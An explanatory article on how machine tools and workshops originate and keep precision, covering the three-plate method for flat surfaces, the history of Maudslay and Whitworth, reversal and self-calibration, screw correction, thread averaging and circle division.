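# Regaining and keeping precision when machines build machines

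## What precision is and why copying seems to lose it

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes parts, usually by cutting metal. Lathes, mills and grinders are the common types. Machine tools make parts for cars, pumps and watches, and also for other machine tools. Older machines therefore cut the bed and spindle of every lathe in use today, still older machines cut the parts of those machines, and so on back to people shaping iron with hand tools.

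The descent is puzzling because tools pass their faults on to their work. If the rail that guides a cutter is bowed, the part comes out bowed too. In Keio University's *The Mother Machine*, Yasuhiro Kakinuma calls the general rule the copying principle: a machine cannot cut parts more precise than itself. If nothing corrected these faults, and each round of building added a little new error, machines would get less precise with every generation.

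They got better, and quickly. Roe (1916), in *English and American Tool Builders*, lists what a machinist had to work with in 1775: chiefly a hammer, a chisel and a file, with calipers and a wooden rule for measuring. James Watt, then struggling to build a full-sized steam engine, complained of an 18-inch cylinder whose long diameter exceeded its short one by three-eighths of an inch, nearly a centimetre. The engineer William Fairbairn, in an 1861 address that Electric Scotland quotes, remembered arriving in Manchester when the city had no planing machines at all, only a few drills and some very imperfect lathes. Today, by Kakinuma's own account, machine tools can cut parts to within a few micrometres. (A micrometre, written μm, is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

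Modern builders also seem to manage without parent machines that are better than the ones they make. Hanson, in *Exploring mother machines*, quotes the head of manufacturing at Mazak, a large builder, who says that the company makes its machine tools on the same standard models it sells. Some builders do buy extra-accurate machines for the job, and Mazak has reason to praise its own products. Still, if quality fell with each round of copying, Mazak could hardly stay in business.

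In the seventeenth century, Spinoza discussed a version of this puzzle in *On the Improvement of the Understanding*. A smith needs a hammer to forge iron, but making that hammer took another hammer, and so on forever, which would mean nobody could ever have worked iron. (He was really arguing against the demand for a method of finding the right method of finding truth.) He answered that people began with what nature supplied, made easy things badly, and used those to make harder things better. This is historically right and resolves the regress, but it doesn't explain how a worse tool can make a better one.

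### Accuracy, repeatability and the two kinds of error

Suppose a lathe has to turn steel shafts 20 mm in diameter. No shaft will be exactly 20 mm, so the designer states a tolerance, the permitted deviation of a dimension from its design value. Here it is 10 μm either way. The machinist cuts ten shafts at one setting, and their diameters measure from 20.028 to 20.032 mm.

Accuracy is how close a dimension or motion comes to its intended value. The lathe's accuracy is poor, since every shaft is about 30 μm too thick and fails. Repeatability is how closely a machine's results agree when it repeats an operation, and the lathe's is excellent, since no two shafts differ by more than 4 μm. EE World's *What are accuracy error and repeatability in sensors* adds that the repeats must be close together in time, with the same operator and instrument. A machine with good repeatability can therefore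 still drift over a year.

The 30 μm excess is a systematic error. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose vocabulary sets international usage, defines this as the component of error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements. Anyone who knows such an error can correct it. Here the machinist moves the cutting tool 15 μm nearer the centre line, which takes 30 μm off the diameter, and the next ten shafts run from 19.998 to 20.002 mm and all pass. The remaining error is random, meaning it varies unpredictably from one operation to the next.

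Now take a second lathe, whose shafts average exactly 20 mm but scatter around it with a standard deviation of 15 μm. Only about half its shafts pass, and no change of setting will help, so the first lathe was the better machine even though it looked bad. Lestrade (2011), in *Dimensional metrology and positioning operations*, equates a tolerance with two standard deviations either way, which covers about 95% of parts if the errors follow a bell curve. By that standard, the second lathe would need a tolerance of ±30 μm. *Three Dimensional Metrology*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces this way of thinking to the precision engineers of the 1960s, who divided a machine's errors into random ones, which they could not predict or correct, and repeatable ones, which they could measure and remove.

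Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on what is known about its cause. One of the builders in Hanson's article says that nobody can make accurate parts in a shop at 50°F one day and 90°F the next. Over that range a 20 mm steel shaft grows by about 5 μm, half the tolerance in the example. Lestrade models such outside influences and subtracts their effect where possible, and otherwise counts them as random. A shop therefore has to count this growth as random error unless it has a thermometer, which lets it treat the growth as systematic.

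Random error also stops being random once the part is made. A shaft that comes out 12 μm too thick stays that thick, so the machinist can measure it and take another cut. (A shaft 12 μm too thin is scrap, so machinists approach the final size gradually from above.) Lestrade treats the measured deviation of a finished part as a known offset, to be allowed for elsewhere in the assembly.

All this correcting needs a reference, which is an object or natural constant used to check a part or machine. For the shaft, the reference is a micrometer, a screw-driven gauge that machinists use to measure diameters. A laboratory has checked the micrometer against a better standard, which was itself checked against a better one, in a chain that ends in the definition of the metre. If the micrometer reads 30 μm low, the first ten shafts seem to be the right size when they are 30 μm too large, and the machinist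 ships them all.

### A scale of sizes

A few sizes recur in discussions of precision. Engineers in the United States still think in thousandths of an inch, each 25.4 μm, and Kowalewski, Alrashed and colleagues (2026), in *Robots That Generate Planarity Through Geometry*, take 25 μm as the typical tolerance of computer-controlled machining. Kakinuma puts the positioning accuracy of industrial robots at around 10 μm, which is coarser than that of the machine tools they often serve. Uhlmann, Polte and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in High- and Ultra-precision Machining*, draw a rough line at 1 μm of shape accuracy between high-precision machining, which is coarser and mostly uses carbide tools, and ultra-precision machining, which is finer, mostly uses diamond tools, and leaves a surface roughness under 10 nanometres (0.01 μm).

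| Size | In micrometres | A part that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1,000 | The cylinder of an early steam engine, with soft packing around the piston |
| A tenth of a millimetre | 100 | A plastic lid that snaps onto its box |
| A thousandth of an inch | 25.4 | An ordinary milled bracket or housing |
| Two ten-thousandths of an inch | about 5 | The parts of a machine that bores engines |
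| 1 micrometre | 1 | The rings of a precision ball bearing |
| A wavelength of green light | about 0.55 | A telescope mirror, which has to be true to a fraction of this |

The table spans a factor of nearly two thousand from top to bottom. Most parts of a machine never need the precision in the lower rows. A lathe's spindle bearings must be much more precise than its cover, which can be a millimetre out without anyone noticing.

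### Copying a shape and originating one

Precision can rise from one machine to the next because a part can get its shape in two ways. In copying, the part takes on the form of a parent, such as a guide rail or a pattern, along with the parent's faults. In originating, the shape comes from a procedure that doesn't need a parent more precise than the part.

The machine that rescued Watt's engine did some of each. In an account Roe reprints, John Farey, an early historian of the steam engine, describes how founders used to bore cylinders. Nothing guided the cutter along its path, so it copied whatever crooked form the casting already had. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavy bar through the cylinder, supported the bar at both ends, and let the cutter slide along it. Two years later Watt's partner Matthew Boulton reported a 50-inch cylinder whose error was everywhere less than the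 thickness of an old shilling, a little over a millimetre. In proportion to its width, that is roughly twenty times better than the cylinder Watt had complained of.

Farey credits the bar, which was straight and acted as a ruler, and this explains part of the gain. A slight permanent bend in the bar makes the bore wider in some places than in others, so the bore's evenness is a copy of the bar's straightness. The bore is round because a cutter fixed to a bar that turns steadily in two bearings moves in a circle, whatever the original shape of the casting, so Wilkinson didn't need a rounder cylinder to copy.

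Kowalewski and colleagues give a recent and much purer case. They built a linkage of thirteen rods in which one joint can move only over the surface of a sphere. The geometry forces the tip of the linkage to move in a plane, although no part of the linkage is a flat surface. When they cut the rods by hand from wooden dowel, the lengths were off by 141.8 μm on average across three versions, but the tip strayed from flatness by only 15.6 μm, about a ninth as much. They did not even need a ruler. They copied one rod of arbitrary length, checked whether sets of copies closed up into polygons, and trimmed those that did not. A single round of this cut the share of rod error that reached the tip from 39% to about 8%.

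The factor of nine is approximate, because the calipers used on the dowels were good only to about 100 μm. Some of the precision also came from outside, since the joints turned on hard steel balls that the team did not make from scratch. The linkage suits light work such as probing or 3D printing, and Kowalewski and colleagues leave heavy cutting to conventional machines. Even so, the result shows that a machine's motion can be several times truer than the parts that produce it.

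Repeated measuring and re-cutting can also achieve high precision. Hanson describes an Ohio firm, Coldwater Machine, that had to hold positions to around 0.0002 inch with ordinary job-shop machine tools. The workers roughed out a part, took it to a measuring machine, and used the measurements to cut it again, gradually approaching the final size. This worked, but it was slow. When the firm bought a more accurate machine, processing time fell by at least 50 to 60 percent.

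Kakinuma's rule that a machine tool cannot make a part more precise than itself describes a single pass in which nobody checks the result. With a check, the machine's systematic errors no longer limit the part's precision. Hackaday's *The Precision Upon Which Civilizations Are Built* (2018) therefore doesn't contradict the rule when it holds that a carefully designed machine tool can do this.

The problem then is how to make a precise reference. Lestrade argues that the measurement used to make a part must be more precise than the part. If every reference needed a better one to make it, we would face the same infinite regress as with Spinoza's hammers. But some references can be made without a better one. Three rough plates rubbed together in alternating pairs all become flatter as they wear, even though none was flat to begin with.

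### Machines that build machines

A replicator is a machine, or a set of machines, that makes working copies of itself. Each round of copying, counted from the first machine, is a generation. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues) describes a 3D printer that prints many of its own parts. The paper points out that a perfect copy is impossible, and settles for a copy "within specified tolerances that will work as well as the original".

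How far copies drift from the original depends on what each one has to match. If each copy only has to come within 10 μm of its parent, the hundredth generation could be off by as much as a millimetre. Checking every copy against the original design instead keeps the hundredth within the same 10 μm as the first.

Few replicators could make everything they need. Closure is the share of its parts, materials and information that a replicator can supply itself, and vitamin parts are those it needs but cannot make. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) cite studies that put attainable closure at 90 to 96% for space manufacturing systems that did not copy themselves. Their examples of likely vitamin parts are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, so the parts that are hard to copy are largely the precise ones. They cite the factories of the United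 States, which can together build more factories, as evidence that full closure is possible.

That proof relies on human labour. According to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Added dimensions boost accuracy*, hand scraping, in which a worker shaves the high spots off a metal surface with a sharp tool, is still key to the accuracy of some of the best machine tools. An industry without human labour would need another way to do that work.

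Some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) assume an industry in which machines build machines. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe a stage of fully autonomous robot factories, and AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the compact gear units in a robot's joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about thirty times present output. Other scenarios start with salvaged equipment and no working supplier of good bearings or gauges.

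Whether either sort of industry could sustain itself depends on whether its machines can regain lost precision, whether they can hold it over many generations of copying, and whether the effort of holding it limits how fast the industry can grow.

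## How flat and square surfaces are made without a reference

Most precise work in a machine shop starts from a flat surface. A lathe's carriage slides on flat-sided tracks, and machinists check heights and angles from a surface plate, a heavy slab with one very flat face. Halsey (1914) wrote in *Methods of Machine Shop Work* that nobody can do precision work of any kind without flat surfaces to start from. Whoever made the first surface plate had nothing flat to check it against. Making a flat plate without a reference takes three plates, a scraper and some paint, and Halsey thought it could be done as well in the wilderness as in the best machine shop.

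### Why two plates are not enough

To compare two plates, a machinist smears one thinly with colour, lays the other face down on it and rubs. Colour comes off wherever the two touch. The machinist scrapes those spots down and tries again, until the colour spreads evenly over the whole face. The plates then fit each other but aren't necessarily flat, since a shallow dome fits a matching bowl just as well. Halsey put the odds at infinity to one that two such plates are curved.

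A little algebra shows what a third plate adds. Let *a* be the height of plate A's centre above its rim, in micrometres, so that a dome has a positive *a* and a bowl a negative one. Let *b* and *c* be the same for plates B and C. Plates A and B fit when the dome of one fills the bowl of the other, which means *a* + *b* = 0. That holds for +8 and −8, or for any other pair of opposites. If every pairing of the three plates has to fit, then

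*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0.

The first two equations make *a* and *c* both equal to −*b*, so *a* = *c*. The third then becomes 2*a* = 0, so *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Physically, at least two of any three curved plates must curve the same way, and those two cannot fit each other.

### One round in micrometres

Suppose plate A starts as a dome of 12 μm, B as a bowl of 4 μm and C as a dome of 5 μm. In Halsey's routine, the machinist first fits A and B to each other. A's dome is 8 μm too tall for B's bowl, so the plates touch in the middle. Scraping 4 μm off the middle of each leaves A a dome of 8 μm and B a bowl of 8 μm. The machinist then puts B aside and fits C to A, scraping only C until it is also a bowl of 8 μm.

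B and C are now duplicates, so when they are put face to face, they touch at the rims and leave a 16 μm gap at the centres, twice the error of either plate. The machinist tries to take the same amount off both rims. Removing exactly 8 μm from each would make both plates flat, but nobody scrapes that evenly, so the table assumes that 60% of the metal removed comes from one plate and 40% from the other.

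| After this step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +12 | −4 | +5 |
| A and B fitted to each other | +8 | −8 | +5 |
| C fitted to A | +8 | −8 | −8 |
| B and C fitted to each other, split 60/40 | +8 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| A fitted to C | +1.6 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| A and B fitted to each other, split 60/40 | −0.32 | +0.32 | −1.6 |

The curvature falls from 8 μm to 1.6 and then to 0.32, a factor of five each time the machinist corrects a pair of duplicates. If one plate takes a fraction *p* of the scraping, the fraction of the error that remains is |1 − 2*p*|. A 70/30 split leaves two fifths of the error, and if that plate took all the scraping, the error would change sign but not shrink. The machinist can therefore divide the scraping quite unevenly without spoiling the result, as long as the split is closer to half and half than to all or nothing.

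Halsey likewise compares the process to a rapidly converging series, and says that after a few passes no further error can be found in the plates. But *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, notes that the plates are truly plane only within the limits of the marking process. Holtzapffel, in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, a nineteenth-century treatise, was less optimistic about the labour. A worker who scrapes one spot too deep has to lower the rest of the face to match, so the last few passes need more care than the first.

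### The twist that three plates miss

The algebra above covers domes and bowls, but not a plate with two opposite corners high and the other two low, like a slightly warped floorboard. Ash, in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, uses three squares of paper to show the problem. Each square has H, for high, at its top left and bottom right corners, and L, for low, at the other two. If you lay two squares side by side, the same way up, and fold one onto the other like closing a book, every H lands on an L. Three plates with this shape therefore fit together in all three pairings, though none is flat.

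Three plates can fit each other in every pairing and still be twisted, because turning a plate face down mirrors it. Let *x* be the distance across the plate and *y* the distance up it, both from the centre, and let the height of the twisted surface be *kxy*. If an identical plate is turned over about its *y* axis and laid on top, its point (−*x*, *y*) lies over (*x*, *y*) on the lower plate. The upper plate's height there is −*kxy*, so the two heights add up to zero everywhere and the plates fit perfectly. For plates A, B and C to fit in every pairing, their twists therefore only need to be equal, and can be any size. Two equal domes, by contrast, clash because mirroring leaves a dome unchanged. Scraping twisted plates to fit shares the original twist among them without removing it.

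Rubbing the plates together doesn't help either. Sliding a twisted plate sideways by a distance *d* changes its height by *kdy*. This change is only a tilt, and a loose plate settles into it unnoticed.

Turning one plate by 90 degrees and trying the pair again reveals the twist. The quarter turn reverses the sign of that plate's twist, so high corners now meet high corners. If the corners are alternately 5 μm above and below the centre, the plates touch at two opposite corners and stand 20 μm apart at the other two, which the marking colour shows at once.

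Ash was not quite right in thinking that only a flat plate could pass both tests. He relied on a rough proof that he never wrote down. A pinwheel-shaped error, with a height proportional to *xy*(*x*² − *y*²), changes sign when mirrored but not when given a quarter turn, so three plates with the same pinwheel error pass both tests. Turning one plate by 45 degrees reveals the error, and so does a long enough slide, because sliding this shape produces more than a tilt. In general, each new way of putting the plates together rules out another family of errors. CircuitousRoot, which collects sources on scraping, recommends Wayne Moore's 1970 book *The Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* to anyone who thinks that three matching plates must be flat.

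### Scraping and lapping

A worker can also correct the same three plates by lapping, which means rubbing them against each other with abrasive in between. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) describes a six-step version. Lapping saves the worker from having to find the high spots, because the abrasive wears them away.

But when plates are rubbed together with abrasive, the worker doesn't choose where the metal comes off. Weinhoffer treats one plate as a fixed control in some steps, yet the abrasive wears the stationary plate as well as the moving one. When the strokes overhang the edge, the upper plate tends to become hollow and the lower one domed, which is how telescope makers grind concave mirrors. Knight's *The Mechanician*, another old manual, had workers stand the plates on each edge in turn for the final rubbing, to even out the wear. Holtzapffel found abrasive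 hard to control and liked it least on cast iron, which is soft and porous.

Scraping takes metal only from the marked spots, so errors shrink predictably. The work is slow and depends on a trained eye and hand. Bharat Skills, the Indian government's training site, still teaches the three-plate method to fitters. Lapping leaves a smoother face, though, and suits a part that is already close to the right shape. Halsey advised specifying scraping where planing wasn't good enough, and lapping where scraping wasn't.

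### What Maudslay and Whitworth did

The history of the method is more complicated than Halsey's account, which credits all of it to Joseph Whitworth, the Manchester toolmaker, and says that no one knew how to make a truly flat surface before his 1840 paper. In 1825 Whitworth went to work for Henry Maudslay, the London engineer better known for his screw-cutting lathe. According to an 1888 obituary in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, he worked out the three plates in his lodgings during that time, after the man at the next bench told him he knew nothing about it.

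James Nasmyth, later famous for the steam hammer, started at Maudslay's in May 1829. In his autobiography, which anvilfire reproduces, he remembers standard planes on the workmen's benches. The men made them three at a time, rubbed each against the others, and removed the last high points with steel scrapers. They also knew about twist, which they called cross-winding. Nasmyth believed the method was a very old "dodge". He was writing about fifty years later, and what he saw might have included Whitworth's improvements. Still, Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* also describes Whitworth as "following Maudslay", and an 1887 obituary acknowledges that others had proposed the true plane before him.

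Whitworth's claim was narrower than Halsey's. He said that the best earlier planes were made by planing and then grinding, that they were never true, and that his first step was to replace grinding with scraping. If Nasmyth remembered correctly, even that step wasn't entirely new, though Whitworth certainly publicized it.

Whitworth complained in his 1840 paper, *On Plane Metallic Surfaces, and the Proper Mode of Preparing Them*, that a true surface was "almost unknown" in practice. He thought lathes and planing machines needed true surfaces most, because they pass their faults on to every other machine. He also showed the audience his plates, which floated on each other almost without friction. According to CircuitousRoot, the printed versions of the paper differ, and Whitworth's marking colour was red ochre in oil.

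No measurement supports the figures that popular histories often give for the flatness of Maudslay's and Whitworth's surfaces. Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020), for example, describes Maudslay's surfaces as accurate to a thousandth of an inch and Whitworth's as a hundred times flatter, which would be about 0.25 μm. Scraping usually leaves hollows a few micrometres deep, so 0.25 μm could at best describe the tops of the high spots.

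The millionth of an inch (0.025 μm) associated with Whitworth is a difference in length that his measuring machine could detect between two bars, not the flatness of a plate. The Royal Society's *Millionth measuring machine* quotes an 1877 book that calls it a machine for comparison more than for simple measurement. It didn't suit everyday work, and according to the Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine*, the workshop version measured to a 40,000th of an inch (about 0.6 μm). Even that was far finer than the standard of Whitworth's youth, when a good workman did well to get a shaft right to a 32nd of an inch (0.8 mm).

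### Straight edges and right angles

Long, narrow plates made the same way become straight edges, the rulers that machinists hold against a surface to check whether it is flat. The algebra is the same, and an edge is too thin for twist to matter. But a straight edge can have its own hidden error, a gentle S-shape, which fits a copy of itself when one of the two is turned end for end. The worker therefore has to test each pair both ways round.

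Joiners had found a way to make straight edges with only two boards. In a footnote to *Section V Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, Holtzapffel describes how they plane two boards until the edges fit face to face, which makes the errors opposite (*a* + *b* = 0). Then they stand the boards side by side with the ends level and run their fingers across the edges. If they can't feel a step anywhere, the errors are also equal (*a* − *b* = 0), so both must be zero. *The testing of plane surfaces* is therefore wrong to call working in triplicate the only way of originating a true plane, at least if its claim extends to straight edges. Metalworkers continued to use three pieces.

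A machinist's square is an L-shaped or triangular block with one 90-degree corner. In the method Halsey attributes to Whitworth, two squares stand back to back on a straight edge. If they fit without a gap, their angles add up to 180 degrees, but one may be slightly over 90 and the other under by the same amount. Comparing both with a third square rules this out, as the third plate did for flatness, because all three pairs can fit only if every angle is 90 degrees.

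Halsey gives a quicker method that relies on the angles of any four-sided sheet adding up to 360 degrees. The worker cuts three corners of a metal sheet to fit the doubtful square. If the square is too wide by an angle *e*, each of those corners is too, so the fourth corner is too narrow by 3*e*. When the worker tries the square on the fourth corner, the gap is 4*e*, four times a fault that may have been too small to see.

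A builder who has straight edges can correct the tracks of a new planing machine by scraping them, instead of leaving them as an older planing machine cut them. Halsey thought this was what stopped faults from building up from one machine to the next, because every new planer is then one step from the original standard. He admitted that some makers got good enough tracks without scraping, but thought they had started with scraped tracks and had to go back to scraping from time to time.

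### Reversal and self-calibration

The joiner's two boards, the quarter turn and the doubled gap between duplicate plates all use the same method. The worker compares two things, rearranges them so that one error changes sign while the other stays the same, and compares them again. These two readings are enough to find both errors.

An inclinometer is an electronic level that measures slope in microradians (one microradian is a rise of 1 μm per metre). By taking a second reading with the instrument turned 180 degrees, the user can separate the slope from the instrument's own error, even if the error is larger. For example, if the floor slopes by 50 microradians and the instrument has an unknown offset of 200, the first reading is 250. Turning the instrument reverses the sign of the slope but not of the offset, so the second reading is 150. Half the difference between the readings is the true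 slope, 50, and half their sum is the offset, 200, which the user can subtract from later readings. Lestrade uses this calculation in surveying particle accelerators.

Metrologists call this reversal. It is one of a group of methods called self-calibration, which find an instrument's errors without a better reference, by comparing or rearranging uncalibrated objects. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveyed these methods and tried to identify what they have in common, in the hope that others could invent new ones. A tutorial that Evans and Vivek Badami prepared for the American Society for Precision Engineering covers flatness, straightness, squareness, level, the small balls on the tips of measuring probes, and scales for angle and length. Most of the techniques need only algebra and trigonometry.

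Self-calibration also makes precision less dependent on handwork. Whitworth had to make his plates flat, but someone who knows an instrument's error can subtract it from the measurements instead of physically correcting the instrument.

### The three-flat test

Makers of optics do this with glass. An interferometer shines light onto two surfaces that face each other and works out the gap between them from the pattern the reflections make. It can see only the sum of the two surfaces' errors, just as rubbing two plates together does. So the operator measures three flats in pairs. Call their heights at some point *t*₁, *t*₂ and *r*, and the readings *m*₁ = *t*₁ + *t*₂, *m*₂ = *t*₁ + *r* and *m*₃ = *t*₂ + *r*. Then

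*t*₂ = (*m*₁ + *m*₃ − *m*₂) / 2.

Readings of 6, 3 and 5 nanometres, for example, give *t*₂ = 4, and from that *t*₁ = 2 and *r* = 1. The equations are the three-plate equations with the readings in place of zero. Three plain pairings also have the mirror problem, so they give an exact answer only along the line about which the flats are mirrored, where each point faces its own counterpart.

Poyneer, McCarville and colleagues (2014), in *Sub-nanometer flattening of a 45-cm long, 45-actuator x-ray deformable mirror*, needed such a test because their mirror was to be flatter than the reference surface in their interferometer. The mirror was a silicon bar with 45 small actuators along its back that bent it into shape. The three-flat test showed that the reference surface deviated by up to about 5 nm in either direction along the measured line. The team subtracted this error from every reading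 so that they would not bend the mirror to match it. Adjusting the actuators then reduced the mirror's root-mean-square error, a kind of average over the surface, from 19 nm to 0.7 nm. The second figure leaves out ripples too short for the actuators to affect.

The interferometer could measure only 28 cm at a time, so Poyneer and colleagues measured the 45 cm mirror in three overlapping pieces. The pieces agreed closely where they overlapped, which is good evidence against most errors in the calibration. The agreement can't rule out a simple overall curvature, though, because shifting a shallow parabola sideways changes it only by a tilt, and the team adjusted the tilts to join the pieces. To rule out such a curvature, they depended on the three-flat test itself and on earlier mirrors, for which the same method had agreed well with measurements by another instrument and with X-rays. They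 acknowledge that the calibration may be slightly wrong, and the mirror slightly less flat than they report.

### What self-calibration cannot remove

Repeatability limits the accuracy of a reversal, which removes only errors that stay the same between the two readings. Any random error goes straight into the answer. With independent noise of 0.3 nm in each of the three readings, about what Poyneer and colleagues' instrument had, the formula above gives *t*₂ to within about 0.26 nm. Averaging many readings reduces this error, as long as nothing drifts in the meantime.

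Something usually drifts between the two readings. If the inclinometer's offset moves by 20 microradians, the slope is wrong by 10. Lestrade's remedy is to turn the instrument round within about a minute, even while it is still warming up. An inclinometer bolted permanently to a structure can't be turned, so its offset has to stay steady for as long as it is in use, which is much harder to achieve.

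Gravity complicates this work because it pulls in the same direction when the part is turned over. A plate that sags under its own weight may sag differently on the bench than it did when the machinist scraped it. Whitworth supported his plates on three points because three feet always carry a plate in the same way, while a plate on four feet rocks or bends to fit the bench. Knight tested for sag by trying a plate against a stiff standard both lying flat and standing upright. If the colour looked the same in both positions, the plate was stiff enough.

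Uneven heating bends the plates. A solid iron plate half a metre long and 10 cm thick domes by about 3.4 μm if its top is 1°C warmer than its underside. That is twice the curvature left after the first correction of duplicates in the worked example. A machinist who starts the next round too soon after handling the plates may therefore scrape in a fault that appears when they cool.

The material also has to keep its shape. Poyneer and colleagues' mirror was accurate to 3.5 nm after polishing, but gluing on the actuators and assembling it raised the error to 19 nm. Surface plates wear where people use them most, so they need upkeep, though this doesn't require a better plate from outside. Holtzapffel recommended keeping one of the three originals safely apart and using it only to make or correct others, since copying a good standard is far easier than originating one. Halsey allowed unlimited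 copying from the originals, provided they went through the three-plate process again now and then.

Turning and comparing plates cannot establish a unit of length. Lestrade points out that three angles fix the shape of a triangle but not its size. Likewise, three flat plates and three true squares would be equally flat and square at twice the scale, so a workshop that had made them all perfectly without a reference would still have no standard for the metre.

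## How screws, circles and lengths become more accurate than their parents

Building a lathe takes a good screw and round holes as well as flat plates and true squares. The screw moves the tool a known distance for each turn of a handle, and the spindle turns in the holes. Gears and instrument scales need circles cut into equal parts. A builder can make each of these more accurate than the ones before it, though the extra accuracy comes from a different source in each case. Length has to come from a standard bar or from nature.

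### Screws

On a screw-cutting lathe, a long screw called the lead screw moves the tool. Gears connect the lead screw to the work, so the tool advances a fixed distance with each turn of the work, cutting a spiral groove called the thread. The distance from one turn of the thread to the next is the pitch. With equal gears, a lead screw whose pitch is 1% too small cuts screws whose pitch is also 1% too small.

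Henry Maudslay had no good lead screw to copy when he made his first ones. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916), a chapter of Roe's book, describes how he pressed a hardened, crescent-shaped knife at a slight angle against a turning cylinder of wood, tin or brass. The blade bit in and drove the cylinder slowly along while a second tool cut the thread. The angle of the knife therefore set the pitch. The hundreds of screws Maudslay made this way agreed remarkably well with each other, and he put the best into his first screw-cutting lathe in about 1797.

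The lathe could not improve on them by itself, because, as *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* points out, it could only transfer to the work whatever accuracy its builder had put into it. But a change of gears will correct a pitch known to be off by a constant proportion. Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, had done this in the 1770s. His *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments* explains that he needed a screw about 1% coarser than his guide screw, so he connected the two with wheels of 198 and 200 teeth. Roe had heard of a Ramsden lathe with change gears but could find no description of it, and he credited Maudslay with the idea of cutting many pitches from one lead screw. Ramsden's description had been in print since 1777, so Maudslay's achievement lay more in building a strong, practical machine and refining its screws.

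According to Holtzapffel, in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, Maudslay refined his screws in several ways. He turned the guide screw end for end, used different parts of it, and linked two guide screws so that the tool followed the average of their motions. He eventually had a brass screw about seven feet long with an error of less than a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm) over its whole length. Gears were little use for correcting so small an error, because a correction of one part in a thousand takes a wheel of 1,000 teeth and another of 999.

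Maudslay instead mounted the tool on the short arm of a bent lever. The long arm, ten times longer, followed a straight bar beside the lathe. The lever had no effect when the bar was parallel to the tool's path. Maudslay set the bar five-eighths of an inch out of parallel, so the lever drew the tool back by a sixteenth of an inch over the length of the cut, and the new screw came out the right length. The lever also made the adjustment easy, because any error in setting the bar was ten times smaller at the screw. The added accuracy came from the standard measure Maudslay had used to check the old screw.

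A straight bar corrects only an error that grows evenly along the screw. In 1810 Maudslay and his friend Barton, who had worked on the same problem by another method, each made a 15-inch screw of the same pitch. The two matched along their whole length when laid side by side, and their makers considered them perfect. Then the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined them with a pair of microscopes, comparing spans of 20, 50 or 100 threads from different places. He found them "full of all kinds of errors". Some stretches were coarser than others, and some threads were "drunk", meaning their slope varied as they went round.

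Troughton's test compared parts of a screw with other parts of the same screw, so it needed no standard inch. It could find unevenness but not the average pitch. A builder who has mapped the unevenness can file the lathe's correcting bar to a matching curve and cut a better screw. Builders kept making special machines for this sort of work, such as the Science Museum Group's *Lead screw correcting lathe and accessories by Armstrong Whitworth and Co*, from 1904.

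### What averaging gains

One of Maudslay's best screws was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch. Its nut was a foot long, so it gripped 600 threads at once. *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) reports that the screw was meant for dividing the scales of astronomical instruments and won a government award of £1,000. The long nut made the motion smoother than the threads were.

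Suppose each thread sits slightly away from its proper place, by errors *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and the nut touches *N* threads. If the nut gives a little, it settles where the pushes of all the threads balance, which is at their average error:

*e* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*.

Suppose the thread errors are independent and centred on zero, each with standard deviation σ. Their variances add, so the sum of *N* errors has variance *N*σ². Dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*², so the nut's error has variance σ²/*N* and standard deviation σ/√*N*. If the threads are typically 10 μm out, a nut on 600 of them is typically out by 10/√600, or about 0.4 μm.

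A nut must be four times as long to halve the error by averaging. Averaging only two guide screws, as Maudslay did, removes less than a third of their independent error.

The formula fails when the errors are not independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average becomes

σ² [1/*N* + ρ(1 − 1/*N*)],

which never falls below ρσ², however long the nut. A correlation of only 1% raises the error in the example from 0.4 μm to 1.1 μm, and even an endless nut would still be 1 μm out. Real screws have plenty of shared error. If the whole thread is slightly coarse, every part of it is coarse, and a foot-long nut can't smooth out a fault that builds up over five feet. A drunk thread wobbles in step along the entire screw, so a half-nut that touches only one side meets the same error at every turn.

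The nut also has to flex. A perfectly stiff nut touches only the few threads that stick out furthest and follows those. A slightly flexible nut, or one worn in by use, comes much closer to a true average.

### Circles

A circle has an advantage over a screw because the angles around it always add up to 360 degrees. Someone who divides a circle into three arcs knows before measuring them that they average exactly 120 degrees.

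To find the individual arcs, the worker fixes two microscopes roughly 120 degrees apart. The worker does not need to know the exact angle between them, *g*. The worker turns the circle so that each arc passes under the microscopes in turn, and notes how much longer or shorter than *g* it is. Suppose the readings are +7, −2 and +4 arcseconds (an arcsecond is a 3,600th of a degree). The three arcs then add up to 3*g* + 9 arcseconds. They must also add up to 360 degrees, so *g* is 120 degrees minus 3 arcseconds, and the arcs are 4 arcseconds too long, 5 too short and 1 too long. The worker has calibrated both the circle and the microscopes without an outside standard of angle.

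The same steps work for any number of arcs, though errors in the readings and an off-centre axle still affect the answer. On a wheel 45 inches across, an axle 1 μm off centre shifts some marks by about a third of an arcsecond. Averaging readings from two opposite points on the circle cancels this shift, because it is forward on one side and backward on the other.

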